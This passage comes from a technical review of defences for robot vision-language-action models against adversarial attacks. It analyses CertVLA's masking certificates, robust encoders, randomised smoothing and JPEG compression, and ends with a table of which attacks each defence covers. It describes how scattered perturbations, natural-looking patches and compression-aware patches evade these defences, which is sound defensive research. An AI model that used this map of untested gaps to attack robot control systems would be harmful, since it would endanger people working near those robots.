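CertVLA assumes that an attacker changes a single connected region in a camera view, and that the region fits inside a square $P$ pixels wide. If the masks are $M$ pixels wide and start every $s$ pixels, some mask is sure to cover the whole region when

$$P \le M-s+1$$

With masks 75 pixels wide that start every 38 pixels, the largest square region that always fits inside one mask is 38 pixels wide. Lu, Peng and colleagues use this size in several of their experiments. Such a region covers 2.9% of a 224×224 image, and the usual 50×50 patch would not fit in it. A patch rotated by 45° also needs a square about 1.4 times as wide. The main paper doesn't give the patch size for its main results, but reports that both success and certification fall as the size limit rises.

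A patch seen by two cameras will usually appear in a different place in each image. To remove it from both, CertVLA would need a mask for each pair of places, unless it certified only one view. The main paper doesn't explain how CertVLA deals with this.

Lu, Peng and colleagues set the threshold to guarantee that at least half of new clean episodes pass. They score each clean calibration episode by the smallest threshold at which the whole episode would pass. With 99 calibration episodes, they use the 50th lowest score as the threshold. Unless many scores are tied, about half of clean episodes should then fail, yet for one model, 94% of attacked episodes both pass and succeed. Perhaps the calibration episodes were longer or harder, but the main paper doesn't explain the difference.

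### Success and certification rates

Lu, Peng and colleagues tested CertVLA in LIBERO with patches and with adversarial textures on objects. The table gives average percentages over the four suites. A certified success is an episode in which the robot completes the task and every prediction passes.

| Model | Success, patch | Certified success, patch | Success, texture | Certified success, texture |
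|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.75 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.75 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These are the highest success rates under attack reported for any run-time defence, but they are hard to compare with the others because the table doesn't include success rates without the defence or without an attack. The OpenVLA result also depends on extra training. The original OpenVLA completes 76.5% of tasks without an attack, and 53.7% on Long, while the retrained version completes 94% and 88% under attack. Some of that improvement must come from the training.

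Results on Long with adversarial textures are much worse for both OpenVLA models, at 37% and 40% success.

On a real Piper arm controlled by π0.5, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. A rise from four to six in ten trials could easily be chance. There are no results for CertVLA without a patch, either on this arm or in simulation, so its effect on normal performance is unknown. Larger masks lowered success under attack, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, which suggests that hiding so much of the scene does some harm.

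### How much computation does it take?

The main paper gives no timings, but the procedure determines how many times the model must run for each prediction. The table shows two grids of masks that would cover a 38-pixel patch.

| Masks | Width of each mask | Fewest runs | Most runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 75 pixels | 27 | 651 |
| 8×8 | 61 pixels | 66 | 4,161 |

CertVLA needs the fewest runs when the first mask passes. OpenVLA takes about 0.27 seconds per run on an RTX 4090 GPU, according to Zhu and colleagues, so 27 runs would take about seven seconds and 66 almost eighteen. Processing several masked images together would reduce the time, and models that predict several movements at once need fewer predictions. Even so, CertVLA would be difficult to use on a robot that must react quickly.

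### Why the changed region has to be contiguous

Masking works because a contiguous patch can be in only a limited number of places. A patch of 4×4 visual tokens, aligned with OpenVLA's 16×16 grid, has 13×13 = 169 possible positions, and a much smaller number of larger masks can cover them all. An attacker who may choose any 25 of the 256 tokens has

$$\binom{256}{25}\approx 3\times10^{34}$$

possible choices. Just two altered squares in opposite corners are enough to defeat single masks, since only a mask over the whole image would cover both.

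A certificate for one contiguous patch therefore gives no protection against ADVLA's scattered changes. Even if ADVLA selected a compact 5×5 block, it would be 70 pixels wide, over CertVLA's 38-pixel limit.

Certificates for scattered changes exist for image classifiers. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2020), Levine and Feizi classify an image many times, each time hiding all but a few randomly chosen pixels, and take a vote. If most of the random selections miss every altered pixel, the attacker can't flip enough votes to change the result.

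The same idea would be impractical for 25 altered squares out of 256. A random selection of six squares avoids all 25 in 53.6% of cases, but with seven squares this falls to 48.3%, which is too low for a certificate. The robot would therefore have to act on only six squares and choose the same action in more than 96% of selections. This seems unachievable, since OpenVLA-OFT completed only 19.6% of its tasks with 32 randomly chosen tokens out of 512.

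### Encoders trained against faint noise

A defence against ADVLA can instead use the fact that each colour value changes very little. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues retrain the image encoder CLIP to keep its features stable under the worst small perturbation they can find. For each training image $x$, they minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\big\|^2$$

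where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one and $\varepsilon$ the L∞ budget. This resembles the patch term that Xu and colleagues use, with faint noise in place of the patch.

The training covers perturbations of up to 4/255 across the whole image, so it also covers changes to any 25 squares, however scattered. But this kind of training gives no provable guarantee, and ADVLA's published update rule may allow changes larger than 4/255.

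OpenVLA would also need robust versions of both DINOv2 and SigLIP, adapted to its robot data. No one seems to have published a test of such encoders in a VLA model under ADVLA or a similar attack. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ADVLA, did not test any defences.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier against faint changes anywhere in the image. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, no perturbation below a certain total size can change it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses smoothing for a different purpose, gives this definition and credits the proof to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

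The size here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability $p$, the certified radius is at least

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. ADVLA can change 14,700 colour values by up to 4/255 each. On a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, the largest L2 norm is

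$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{14{,}700}\approx1.9$$

Changing the whole image by 4/255 would give an L2 norm of 6.1, so sparsity makes the defender's job easier here, but it is still hard. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the model would have to give the same answer on 99.993% of noisy copies. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 42,000 runs, which would take OpenVLA roughly three hours for a single movement. With a $\sigma$ of 1, about 100 runs could be enough, but the noise would be as large as the whole colour range and would hide most of the scene. A 50×50 patch can have an L2 norm of 87, far beyond any useful radius.

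Smoothing robot actions also requires defining when two actions count as the same answer. OpenVLA's neighbouring action bins represent almost identical movements, so harmless variation could split the vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, suggest first sorting a model's responses into classes, such as commands to a service robot. They also argue that smoothing can use a hundred to a thousand times fewer samples with little loss. In the ADVLA example, though, a hundredth of the runs at a $\sigma$ of 0.5 could certify a radius of only about 1.2, even if every copy gave the same answer. The researchers validated their theory on jailbreak-style attacks, which try to get harmful responses from a model, not on robot control.

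### Compressing the image

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which might remove part of a perturbation. It takes little compute and needs no training, and several teams have tried it against patches.

JPEG compression worked best against DRIFT (Tae and Lee, 2026), an attack on π0 and π0.5. On π0, the DRIFT patch covers 32×32 pixels of the wrist camera's view of the gripper and disrupts the first step in which the model turns noise into an action. Without compression, the patch made π0 fail almost every task it could otherwise complete. At a JPEG quality of about 50 or lower, π0 failed between 0 and 12% of those tasks on three LIBERO suites. On the Long suite, the failure rate stayed at 16% to 21% even under the strongest compression.

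Tae and Lee then let the attacker include compression in the optimisation. At quality 50, attack success rose from 2% to 28.7%. Compression still prevented most of the damage in this test, but far less than it did against the old patch.

Other patches survive compression much better. Han and colleagues report that DURA, whose patches look like natural images, still caused failure rates of 90% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST at a JPEG quality of 10. A natural-looking patch may contain less of the fine detail that compression removes. Reducing the number of colours or adding Gaussian noise had even less effect on DURA. The attention-placed patch by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues was also almost unaffected by JPEG compression and blurring.

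ADVLA's changes are much fainter, so they should be easier to erase. JPEG represents each 8×8 block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one. At quality 50, the standard table rounds brightness strengths in steps of 10 to 121, depending on the pattern. Random changes of 4 colour levels typically alter each strength by about 4, which usually leaves the rounded value the same. But ADVLA's changes aren't random, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether they survive compression.

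### Which attacks each defence covers

The table covers only tests on VLA models. "Tested" means someone ran the experiment, whether or not the defence worked. "Excluded" means the attack falls outside the defence's assumptions. The adaptive column covers patches, and the last column covers ADVLA or similar attacks.

| Defence | Optimised patch made in advance | Attention-capturing patch | Adaptive patch attack | Scattered changes of about 4/255 |
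|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD defence, APEX | tested | untested | untested | untested |
| BYOVLA | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| RECLAIM | tested | tested | untested | untested |
| VPC | tested | tested | tested | untested |
| Suppressing one internal feature | tested | no test known | no test known | no test known |
| Encoder trained on EDPA patches | tested | tested, almost no protection | tested, partial protection | untested |
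| SARF, APFT | tested | tested | tested, same objective only | untested |
| STRONG-VLA | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| JPEG compression | tested, mixed results | no test known | tested, partial protection | no test known |
| CertVLA | tested | tested | covered by the proof, within the size limit | excluded |
| Encoder trained against L∞ noise | excluded | excluded | excluded | no test known |
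| Randomised smoothing | excluded | excluded | excluded | no test known |
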